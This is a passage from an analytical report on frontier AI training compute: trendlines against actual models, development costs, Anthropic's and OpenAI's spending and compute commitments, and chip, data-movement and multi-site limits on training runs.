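Only projections are available for later dates. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one). Its central projection for 2030 is over 200. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed 10^25 within months.

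The totals also depend on what counts as a model. Epoch AI counts only training runs that start from scratch. It counts V3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator who counted every released version would get a much higher number.

### The trendline against the record

The 2022 trendline stood at about 8.6×10^25 FLOP at the end of 2021. Extending it at one doubling every 3.4 months gives a figure to set beside each large model:

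| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | 2022 trendline | Trendline ÷ estimate | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1×10^23 | 1.7×10^24 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 1.6×10^27 | 80 | 21 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | 9.8×10^27 | 200 | 26 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | 1.8×10^29 | 400 | 29 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 4.8×10^29 | 1,000 | 34 |

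Errors in the estimates are too small to explain gaps of this size. Even if GPT-4 took 31 times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, which is the upper limit of Epoch's widest error band, it would still have been below the line. To stay on the line in July 2025, xAI would have needed to run about 140 million H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation. The largest data centre known in November 2026 has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

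Lohn and Musser's forecast that the trend would break within two to three years came true, but mostly because the trend had already broken before they published, as Lyzhov had argued. By early 2022, the record-setting models in Sevilla and colleagues' data had reached only about 10^24 FLOP, while the trendline was already above 10^26.

The 2022 report's estimate for a hypothetical GPT-4 was 3.9×10^25 FLOP, less than twice Epoch AI's figure for the real model. Its example of what a nation-state could afford was 83,000 GPUs running for a year. That comes to about 4.2×10^26 FLOP, slightly less than a private company used to train Grok 4 three and a half years after the report appeared.

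A slower trend would have predicted all this quite closely. Starting from GPT-3, growth of four times a year gives 3.8×10^26 FLOP for July 2025 and five times a year gives 1.2×10^27, with Grok 4 in between. In 2022 Epoch AI published projections in which compute kept doubling every six months, or growing four times a year, for another 8 to 18 years before growth fell back to the pace of Moore's law.

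Choosing the right slower trend in advance was harder. Epoch AI later checked what someone would have found using only data from before GPT-3. Training compute had grown 3.2 times a year across all notable models and 6.9 times a year across the ten largest. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates gives 8×10^24 to 7×10^25 FLOP for the largest run of March 2023. GPT-4 falls inside that range, but the top is nearly nine times the bottom after less than three years.

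The record since Grok 4 is less clear. Fivefold growth would have brought the largest run to more than 3×10^27 FLOP by autumn 2026, but no known run comes near that, and even the forum estimate is less than half of it. Either companies no longer disclose enough for outsiders to identify their largest runs, or the growth of single runs has slowed again.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

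Until GPT-4, each generation of GPT took roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the training that comes afterwards. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use much more reinforcement learning productively, which led to "reasoning" models such as o1. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute then became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

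Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes 1. Tripling post-training adds 2 units and gives a similar improvement to tripling pretraining, which adds 200. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But generating answers for reinforcement learning is slow and expensive with a large model, and finding a recipe that works takes many experiments. The model also needs good problems to train on, which take time to make. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time for this, because Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at programming and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to users.

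Chips were also scarce. You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a 10^27 run would occupy at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. The company also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments.

This advantage shrinks as developers exploit it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months, and tripling post-training would then add as much compute as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI therefore thought the rapid growth could not continue for much more than a year, and expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5.

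### What the total leaves out

GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 took more compute overall, because OpenAI ran more experiments. Experiments had already taken most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Researchers usually leave experiments out when they count training compute. Using financial reports to add them back would be imprecise because, as Denain and Wu point out, experiments use chips less fully than final runs do. A dollar spent on experiments therefore probably buys fewer FLOP.

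The compute used for reinforcement learning is hard to measure even within the final training run. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, from o1-preview to the early version of o3, Epoch AI could only estimate that this additional training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the models they started from.

Developers also use large models to write training data for smaller ones. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. Including it would prevent a company from making a model look small by shifting work to another model. But if ten small models learned from the same large one, its compute would be counted ten times.

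AlphaGo Zero shows how much the usual definition depends on the methods in use at the time. In 2024 Epoch AI excluded it as untypical of modern machine learning because most of its compute went into generating games to learn from. Reasoning models now learn partly from answers they generate themselves, and generating those answers is a growing share of the work. The exclusion made sense for the language models of 2020 to 2024 but would be hard to defend for a trendline that runs to 2026.

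### Did progress still depend on compute?

Lohn and Musser claimed more broadly that progress would depend less on compute than on better algorithms. That looks wrong for the first few years after 2022. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 and was far more capable. Epoch AI attributed about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the preceding decade to scale.

The claim looks better from late 2024 on, because progress sped up while the compute in leading models' final training runs grew slowly. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its compute, although the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. Epoch AI found large gains on standard tests from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score,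 the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Grok 4 is further evidence of this. Its training run was the largest known, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than rivals trained in smaller runs, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Lohn told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result: "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy."

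However, better algorithms did not reduce the demand for compute. Reinforcement learning takes a great deal of compute, as do the experiments needed to make it work. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though the flagship model it released that year had a smaller final training run. Companies found better methods largely by running more experiments on more chips, whereas Lohn and Musser had hoped that better methods would drive progress as compute growth slowed.

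## What does it cost to develop a leading model?

The chip time for a leading model's final training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the largest developers spend tens of billions a year on compute. Published costs for a single model can differ by a factor of ten or more because some cover only the chip time for the final run, while others include the purchase of the chips, or the experiments and salaries behind the model.

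### Pricing a single run

According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was trained on 25,000 A100 chips for about 95 days, or about 57 million chip-hours. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip cost $30,000 to buy, including its share of the servers and network, or $1.50 an hour to rent. Buying the chips would cost $750 million, while renting them for the training run would cost about $86 million.

| What the price covers | Calculation | Result |
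|---|---|---|
| Buying the cluster | 25,000 × $30,000 | $750 million |
| The run's share of a four-year chip life | $750 million × 95 ÷ 1,461 days | $49 million |
| Renting the chips | 57 million hours × $1.50 | $86 million |

A developer that buys its own cluster must pay the full $750 million before training starts, but the chips can later train other models and serve users. Spreading the price over the chips' working life therefore gives a fairer estimate of one model's cost. A three-year life would raise the $49 million to $65 million, and a five-year life would lower it to $39 million. Renting costs more because the price also covers the provider's buildings, electricity, staff, idle chips and profit. Most quick estimates still use rental prices because outsiders can look them up.

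The same arithmetic gives much higher costs for current data centres. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers make up only 60% of the total cost of owning it. If a developer wrote off the whole site over five years and used it for a single three-month training run, the run would cost about $2.1 billion. The true cost would be somewhat lower, since buildings last longer than five years.

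The full cost of development also includes researchers' pay and all the computing done before the final training run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, but did not specify what that figure included.

### How fast the cost has risen

The main study of the earlier years is *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024). They estimated what each model's hardware cost when new and assumed it lost value as fast as newer chips improved in speed per dollar. They calculated the cost of a training run as the value its chips lost during the run, plus electricity. By this method, GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train. The cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and at that rate the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. For a few models, they also estimated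 the full cost of development. Pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29–49% of it, and energy only 2–6%.

Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 2.4. Costs double in under seven months at the newer rate and in nine and a half months at the older one. Starting from $40 million in March 2023, they would reach $1 billion in late 2025 at the newer rate and in late 2026 at the older one. The higher estimate may not mean that growth has sped up, because the older rate starts in 2016 and covers many kinds of model, while Epoch AI's current figures for compute growth cover language models since 2020.

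Grok 4 can be used as a rough check on these growth rates. At 40% utilisation, its 5×10^26 FLOP would take about 351 million H100-hours. Renting them would cost $600 million at the October 2025 price of $1.70 an hour, or $960 million at the price a year later, $2.74. In the GPT-4 example, rental prices give nearly twice the cost that the ownership method does, so the comparable figure for Grok 4 is perhaps $300 million to $500 million. By July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, costs growing 2.4 times a year would have reached about $310 million, and costs growing 3.5 times a year about $740 million. Grok 4 therefore fits the older rate of 2.4 at least as well as the newer rate of 3.5.

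### Cheaper chips

Costs have grown more slowly than compute because chips have improved. Epoch AI finds that since 2023, the computing speed a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49% a year after inflation, which means it doubles every 1.7 years. Speed per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Lohn and Musser's four-year doubling would have meant that price-performance improved by only 19% a year. The actual rate, 49%, is slightly better than their more optimistic case of a doubling every two years. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has been doing, and price-performance improves by 49%, costs grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5. With a four-year doubling, costs would grow by a factor of 4.2 a year, and after five years the largest run would cost three times as much as it does at the actual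 rate.

Developers that rent chips do not always pay less as the chips age. The price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose by 38% in the five months to March 2026, although the chip was more than three years old, because demand had exceeded supply. Lohn and Musser had warned that demand might do so.

### Final runs against all research compute

Before a final run, developers test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI estimated how much of the research budget goes to this earlier work at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both Chinese companies had to disclose their spending on research compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the FLOP used to train each one and convert it into chip-hours and rental cost,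 as in the GPT-3 example.

Denain and Wu assumed H800 chips priced at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, with utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. They then ran a simulation that drew 50,000 combinations of values from these ranges. In each draw, they applied one price and one utilisation to all the models, because errors in these assumptions would probably affect every model in the same direction. Companies pay for research months before they release a model, so they matched each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

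| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | July 2024 – June 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs, in dollars | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other research computing for every dollar it spent on final training runs. The ratio was about seven to one at Z.ai and about three and a half to one at MiniMax. A low figure for a final run, such as the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave for V3, is therefore a poor guide to the total cost of developing the model.

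The percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's total includes only the computing it bought from others, not its own machines. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, and the lower range would make that part of training two to five times as expensive. The general finding that final runs are the smaller part is more reliable than any of the three percentages, because reversing it at all three companies would take large errors in the same direction.

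### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the US before it first sells shares to the public, provided much better figures in October 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In 2025 it spent about $7.3 billion. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

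Revenue has grown even faster. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives figures for the first halves of 2025 and 2026, and later reports on the filing supply the quarters:

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $2.01 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $0.71 |
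| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | $0.59 |

The ratio worsened in the third quarter because Anthropic ran short of capacity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about half of the quarter's compute came from short-term deals, which cost significantly more than multi-year contracts.

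These totals combine research with the cost of serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated a split from press reports: $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for inference, or about 60% to 40%. The inference figure is indirect. Anthropic reportedly kept 40% of its $4.5 billion revenue after the cost of providing its services, and Epoch AI assumed that the other 60% all went on inference. Epoch AI made the same breakdown for the two Chinese companies (in millions of dollars):

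| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Research compute was the largest expense at all three companies. The MiniMax column, which shows $142 million over nine months, conflicts slightly with Denain and Wu, who put the company's spending at $141 million over twelve months. If the nine-month figure is right, the true share of MiniMax's final runs is below 22.6%.

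The filing largely confirms the press figures for Anthropic's compute: the two press figures add up to $6.8 billion, and the filing shows about $7.3 billion. The estimate of its other costs was much too low. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of more than $8 billion, so total expenses were over $12 billion.

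OpenAI is larger than Anthropic and lost more. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the main figures as revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That implies about $17 billion in 2025, more than twice Anthropic's total. If the projected $9 billion for research was accurate, research took slightly over half of OpenAI's compute spending, a slightly smaller share than at Anthropic.

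### Why Anthropic's commitments kept growing

Developers reserve computing capacity years before they use it. Within six weeks, reports of what Anthropic had promised to spend rose from $518 billion to $900.9 billion:

| Date in 2026 | Reported commitments |
|---|---|
| 29 September | $518 billion |
| 26 October | $542–567 billion |
| 28 October | roughly $800 billion |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion |
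| 10 November | $900.9 billion |

Part of the rise was real, because Anthropic kept signing contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a series of deals with SpaceX between May and October. Around the end of September, Anthropic also began signing leases for Anthropic Direct, its plan to run dedicated data centres with partners. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud service rose by nearly $7 billion in one week.

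The rest of the difference probably comes from how people added up the parts, since Anthropic left the overall total blank in its October filing. Forlini counted $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 and 2027 and another $125–150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. The same article lists up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX and $125.2 billion in leases for Anthropic Direct. Together, these come to $788–813 billion, which matches the "roughly $800b" in Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The match is suggestive, though some of the parts could overlap. The periods also differ, since the September figure covered about a decade and the November total runs to 2045.

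Most of this money is due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimum it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft unconditionally at $276.2 billion. Of its $900.9 billion in compute commitments, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Payments therefore rise to an average of about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. To keep spending 59 cents on compute per dollar of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times its current rate.

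### Where the money comes from

Anthropic has raised far more from investors than it has used. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand in October, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. In November the company sold shares to the public for a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

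Some of Anthropic's investors also sell it compute. In April 2026 Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion, agreed to invest up to $25 billion more, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud service over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Much of Amazon's investment can therefore return to it as sales. Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic, and they sell it compute, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned in its filing that these suppliers might put their own computing needs first.

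Lenders pay for much of the equipment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. The largest deal raised $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the machines if the payments stop.

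Broadcom, a chip company that profits from every TPU system sold, agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic defaults. The debt has three parts:

| Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | yes | before the $4.5 billion part |
| $24 billion | 5.75% | yes | before the $4.5 billion part |
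| $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no | last |

Lenders charge 8.5% when they rely on Anthropic alone and 5.75% when they also have Broadcom's promise. On $24 billion, the difference comes to $660 million a year. Only part of that difference reflects the value of the promise, because the lenders charging 5.75% also get their money back first.

The data centres for Anthropic's expansion have similar financing. Companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a computing provider, rents the buildings and leases the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York, lenders still charge 7.75%, perhaps because construction could run late and Google's promise has limits.

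### Can revenue pay for further growth?

Anthropic's recent accounts support the view that a leading AI developer can be profitable. The company spent two dollars on compute for every dollar it earned in early 2025, and about half a dollar by mid-2026. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Its third-quarter loss of $567 million included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had a profit margin of 15% excluding those charges and pay in shares. Most of its much larger net losses came from accounting rules, under which the recorded cost of notes that investors could convert into shares rose with the company's value.

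You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's revenue also grew, from an annual rate of $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Epoch AI expects such growth to make lenders more willing to finance future compute, and concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders arranged much of Anthropic's debt in early 2026, before its revenue surged, so they were already willing to bet on future growth.

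Others doubt that revenue will be enough. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, wrote that Anthropic would probably run through its cash quickly if it could not raise more soon. At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover the next year's commitments twice over even with no revenue, so the danger is in later years, when payments rise. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has fixed obligations to its suppliers but its customers can leave at any time. Quarterly revenue growth also slowed from 144% to 47%, and price cuts and discounts cost the company about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

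There is a stronger case that OpenAI depends on outside money, since it plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than even its annualized revenue as of August. The suppliers' finances are also tightening. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would leave them less to invest in developers or to cover developers' debts.

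Anthropic can pay for its current compute out of revenue, but paying for the capacity it has ordered for the late 2020s depends on uncertain growth. In December 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if the company orders too little, its customers may go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said that Anthropic plans around a revenue scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to exceed about nine times in ten.

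## What limits the size of a training run besides money?

In late 2026, a developer with plenty of money can still run short of chips, electricity or time. Leaving aside the supply of text to train on, the size of a run is the product of five things:

training compute = world's chips × developer's share of them × share of those used for the run × speed achieved × time

Factories can make only so many chips, and rival developers compete for them. A developer also needs chips to serve users and run experiments. Moving data between chips slows a training run, and a very long run ends up using outdated methods. Even with these limits, a run several times larger than Grok 4's, which used 5×10^26 FLOP, is possible today, but the supply of chips will probably slow growth in the size of runs between about 2028 and 2030.

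### Making the chips

An accelerator combines several scarce components. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply the logic with data. TSMC then mounts the two side by side on a thin, densely wired piece of silicon, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that a shortage of any one of these can limit how many accelerators are made.

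Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC expanded that capacity from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, according to figures Epoch AI collected, and the shortage eased.

Memory then became the bottleneck. In May 2026 all three makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Newer chips need more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Logic was easier to get, because the four designers used only 11–12% of the world's advanced wafers and could outbid makers of phones and PCs for more. Getting more will become harder as AI takes a larger share.

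Despite the shortages, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that hyperscalers' capital spending has grown about 70% a year and the computing speed a dollar buys about 49% a year, which together account for the 2.5-fold growth almost exactly (1.70 × 1.49 = 2.53). Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence is not statistically significant and that Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips.

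### How much of the world's capacity one run takes

In January 2026 The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later put total sales to the end of 2025 at about 20 million, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running, since installation takes time. At 40% utilisation, 15 million H100s could do this much in 90 days:

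15 million × 3.96×10^14 FLOP/s × 7.78×10^6 seconds = 4.6×10^28 FLOP

A run of 5×10^26 FLOP is 1.1% of that. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, and capacity grows 2.5-fold, the share doubles every year. The table starts from 1.1% at the beginning of 2026 and also gives a slower and a faster case for capacity:

| Start of year | Capacity grows 2× a year | 2.5× a year | 3× a year |
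|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 2028 | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| 2030 | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| 2032 | over 100% | 69% | 23% |
| Share reaches 100% | December 2030 | mid-2032 | late 2034 |

No developer could use all the world's chips for one run, so the real limit comes sooner. A developer that has 15% of the chips and can spare a third of them could use 5% of the world's capacity, a share the middle column reaches in early 2028. A developer that has 40% and can spare half could use 20%, and would not reach its limit until early 2030.

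The share of capacity that a single run takes may not have started to rise yet. Epoch AI found that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it grows that much during 2026, a run the size of Grok 4's will take only 0.4% of capacity at the end of the year. A forum estimate suggests there was a larger, undisclosed run of 1.3×10^27 FLOP, but even a run of that size would take only about 1.1%.

Lohn and Musser greatly overestimated the supply of chips. They assumed 105 million accelerators at 163 teraFLOP/s each, which is equivalent to about 43 million H100s at 40% utilisation, or nearly three times the world's capacity four years later. They also assumed that data centres bought 28 million Nvidia GPUs a year, whereas Epoch AI's sales estimates for 2022 total about 770,000 of Nvidia's leading AI chips. The larger figure includes slower data-centre GPUs, which explains part of the gap. With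 a more accurate supply figure, the 2022 trendline would have run out of chips even sooner.

### Splitting the work

A developer with enough chips must still divide the training of one model among them. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to do so.

In data parallelism, full copies of the model process different parts of the batch, then combine their adjustments to the parameters so that every copy makes the same change. For every batch, each copy must receive about two numbers per parameter, no matter how few examples it processed. Splitting a batch among more copies therefore reduces the arithmetic each one does, but not the amount of data it must receive.

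Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications within a layer, so each chip holds only a block of that layer's parameters. The chips have to add up partial results at every layer, which requires very fast links. If the blocks are too small, the chips also sit idle while they wait for data from memory. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, so with 8-bit numbers it needs to multiply matrices of roughly 900 by 900 or larger to stay busy.

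Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips different layers. Later groups have to wait for earlier ones, so developers cut the batch into smaller pieces, called microbatches, and send them through one after another. In a simple schedule with *p* groups and *m* microbatches, the fraction of time the chips spend idle is

(*p* − 1) / (*p* − 1 + *m*)

Megatron-Turing NLG, the example in the 2022 report, had 35 such groups. When eight copies of the model shared a batch of 1,920 examples, each copy processed 240, and the chips were idle 12% of the time if each microbatch was a single example. With twelve copies, each processed 160 and the idle time rose to 18%. The extra idle time would explain a little over half of the slowdown per chip that Nvidia and Microsoft measured when they went from 280 servers to 420. Newer schedules can remove nearly all of this idle time by postponing calculations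 that no other group is waiting for.

Expert parallelism, used for mixture-of-experts models, puts different experts on different chips and sends each token's intermediate results to the chips with the experts chosen for it. It works best when the experts get similar numbers of tokens, since otherwise some chips are overloaded while others are idle.

Large runs combine these methods. A simplified calculation by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph indicates that, for a model without experts, a cluster 16 times larger should have twice as many copies of the model and twice as many pipeline groups, and split each layer four times as finely.

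### Batch size, latency and broken chips

Larger batches would help with most of this, because each chip would have more to do between exchanges. But a batch is only a sample of the data, used to estimate which way to adjust the parameters, and beyond a certain size extra examples hardly improve the estimate. A formula from earlier research describes the effect:

improvement per step = maximum improvement / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

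A batch of the critical size achieves half the maximum improvement per step, and a batch twice as large achieves two thirds, so doubling the computation in each step gives only a third more progress.

The steps also have to happen in order, as do the layers within each step. Every exchange between chips has a delay, called latency, even when there is little to send, so a run with enough steps and layers cannot finish within a set time however many chips it uses. For a three-month run with H100-type hardware, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that utilisation would start to fall at about 10^28 FLOP, and that a run above about 10^31 would be impossible. Specialised fast links between servers could raise the point where utilisation starts to fall to about 10^30. If runs grew fivefold a year from the size of Grok 4's, they would reach 10^28 in mid-2027 and 10^31 in autumn 2031.

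The calculation is optimistic in some respects, since it leaves out part of the traffic and assumes that experts share the work evenly. But researchers might raise the limits by finding ways to train with larger batches, or with models that have fewer but wider layers.

The doubts that Lohn and Musser reported in 2022 proved too pessimistic. The largest tests they could draw on used about 3,000 chips, while OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000. According to the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, developers used about 100,000 H100s each for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026. GPT-4's chips did run less efficiently, averaging about a third of their peak speed by the leaked figures, compared with about half in Nvidia's 2021 test. But the eightfold increase in the number of chips far outweighed the loss of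 a third of the speed per chip.

Chip failures become a serious problem in larger clusters. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 has a failure every three and a half minutes, and a cluster of 2.4 million has one every 13 seconds. In ordinary training the chips work in sync, so a single failure interrupts them all.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides the cluster into "learners", each of which trains its own copy of the model and keeps going when another breaks down. A central program collects parameters from the learners that are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, a cluster run as a single learner did useful work 40% of the time, even when it could drop broken machines and continue with the rest. With 16 learners, the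 figure was 86%. Google's physical experiments used only thousands of chips, so there is no direct evidence yet that the method works with millions.

### Training across several sites

Developers already split runs between data centres. Google trained its first Gemini model this way, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. The article also quotes an estimate that Microsoft has signed more than $10 billion of contracts for fibre-optic links between its sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists GPT-4.5 as another model trained at several sites. Nvidia has tested the approach over a longer distance, training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart.

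Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates how much further training across multiple sites could scale. Its hypothetical run uses 10 gigawatts of power and performs 5×10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. The chips are spread across 23 sites in the eastern US, connected by a 4,800 km fibre network. Each site holds a full copy of a 72-trillion-parameter model and processes part of every batch.

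With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run needs about 1.8 million steps, so each step can take 4.8 seconds. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Sending the adjustments takes about another 190 milliseconds over links with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. These delays would lengthen the run by at most 5%. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

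The weak point is the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller experiments. DeepSeek trained V3 with batches of at most 63 million tokens. If that were also the largest useful batch for the imaginary model, the run would need about 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each. Adding a 0.22-second exchange to each step would make the run up to 80% longer. Epoch AI also assumes that engineers have solved the problems of coordinating the chips within each site, although the run is five times larger than the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to start falling.

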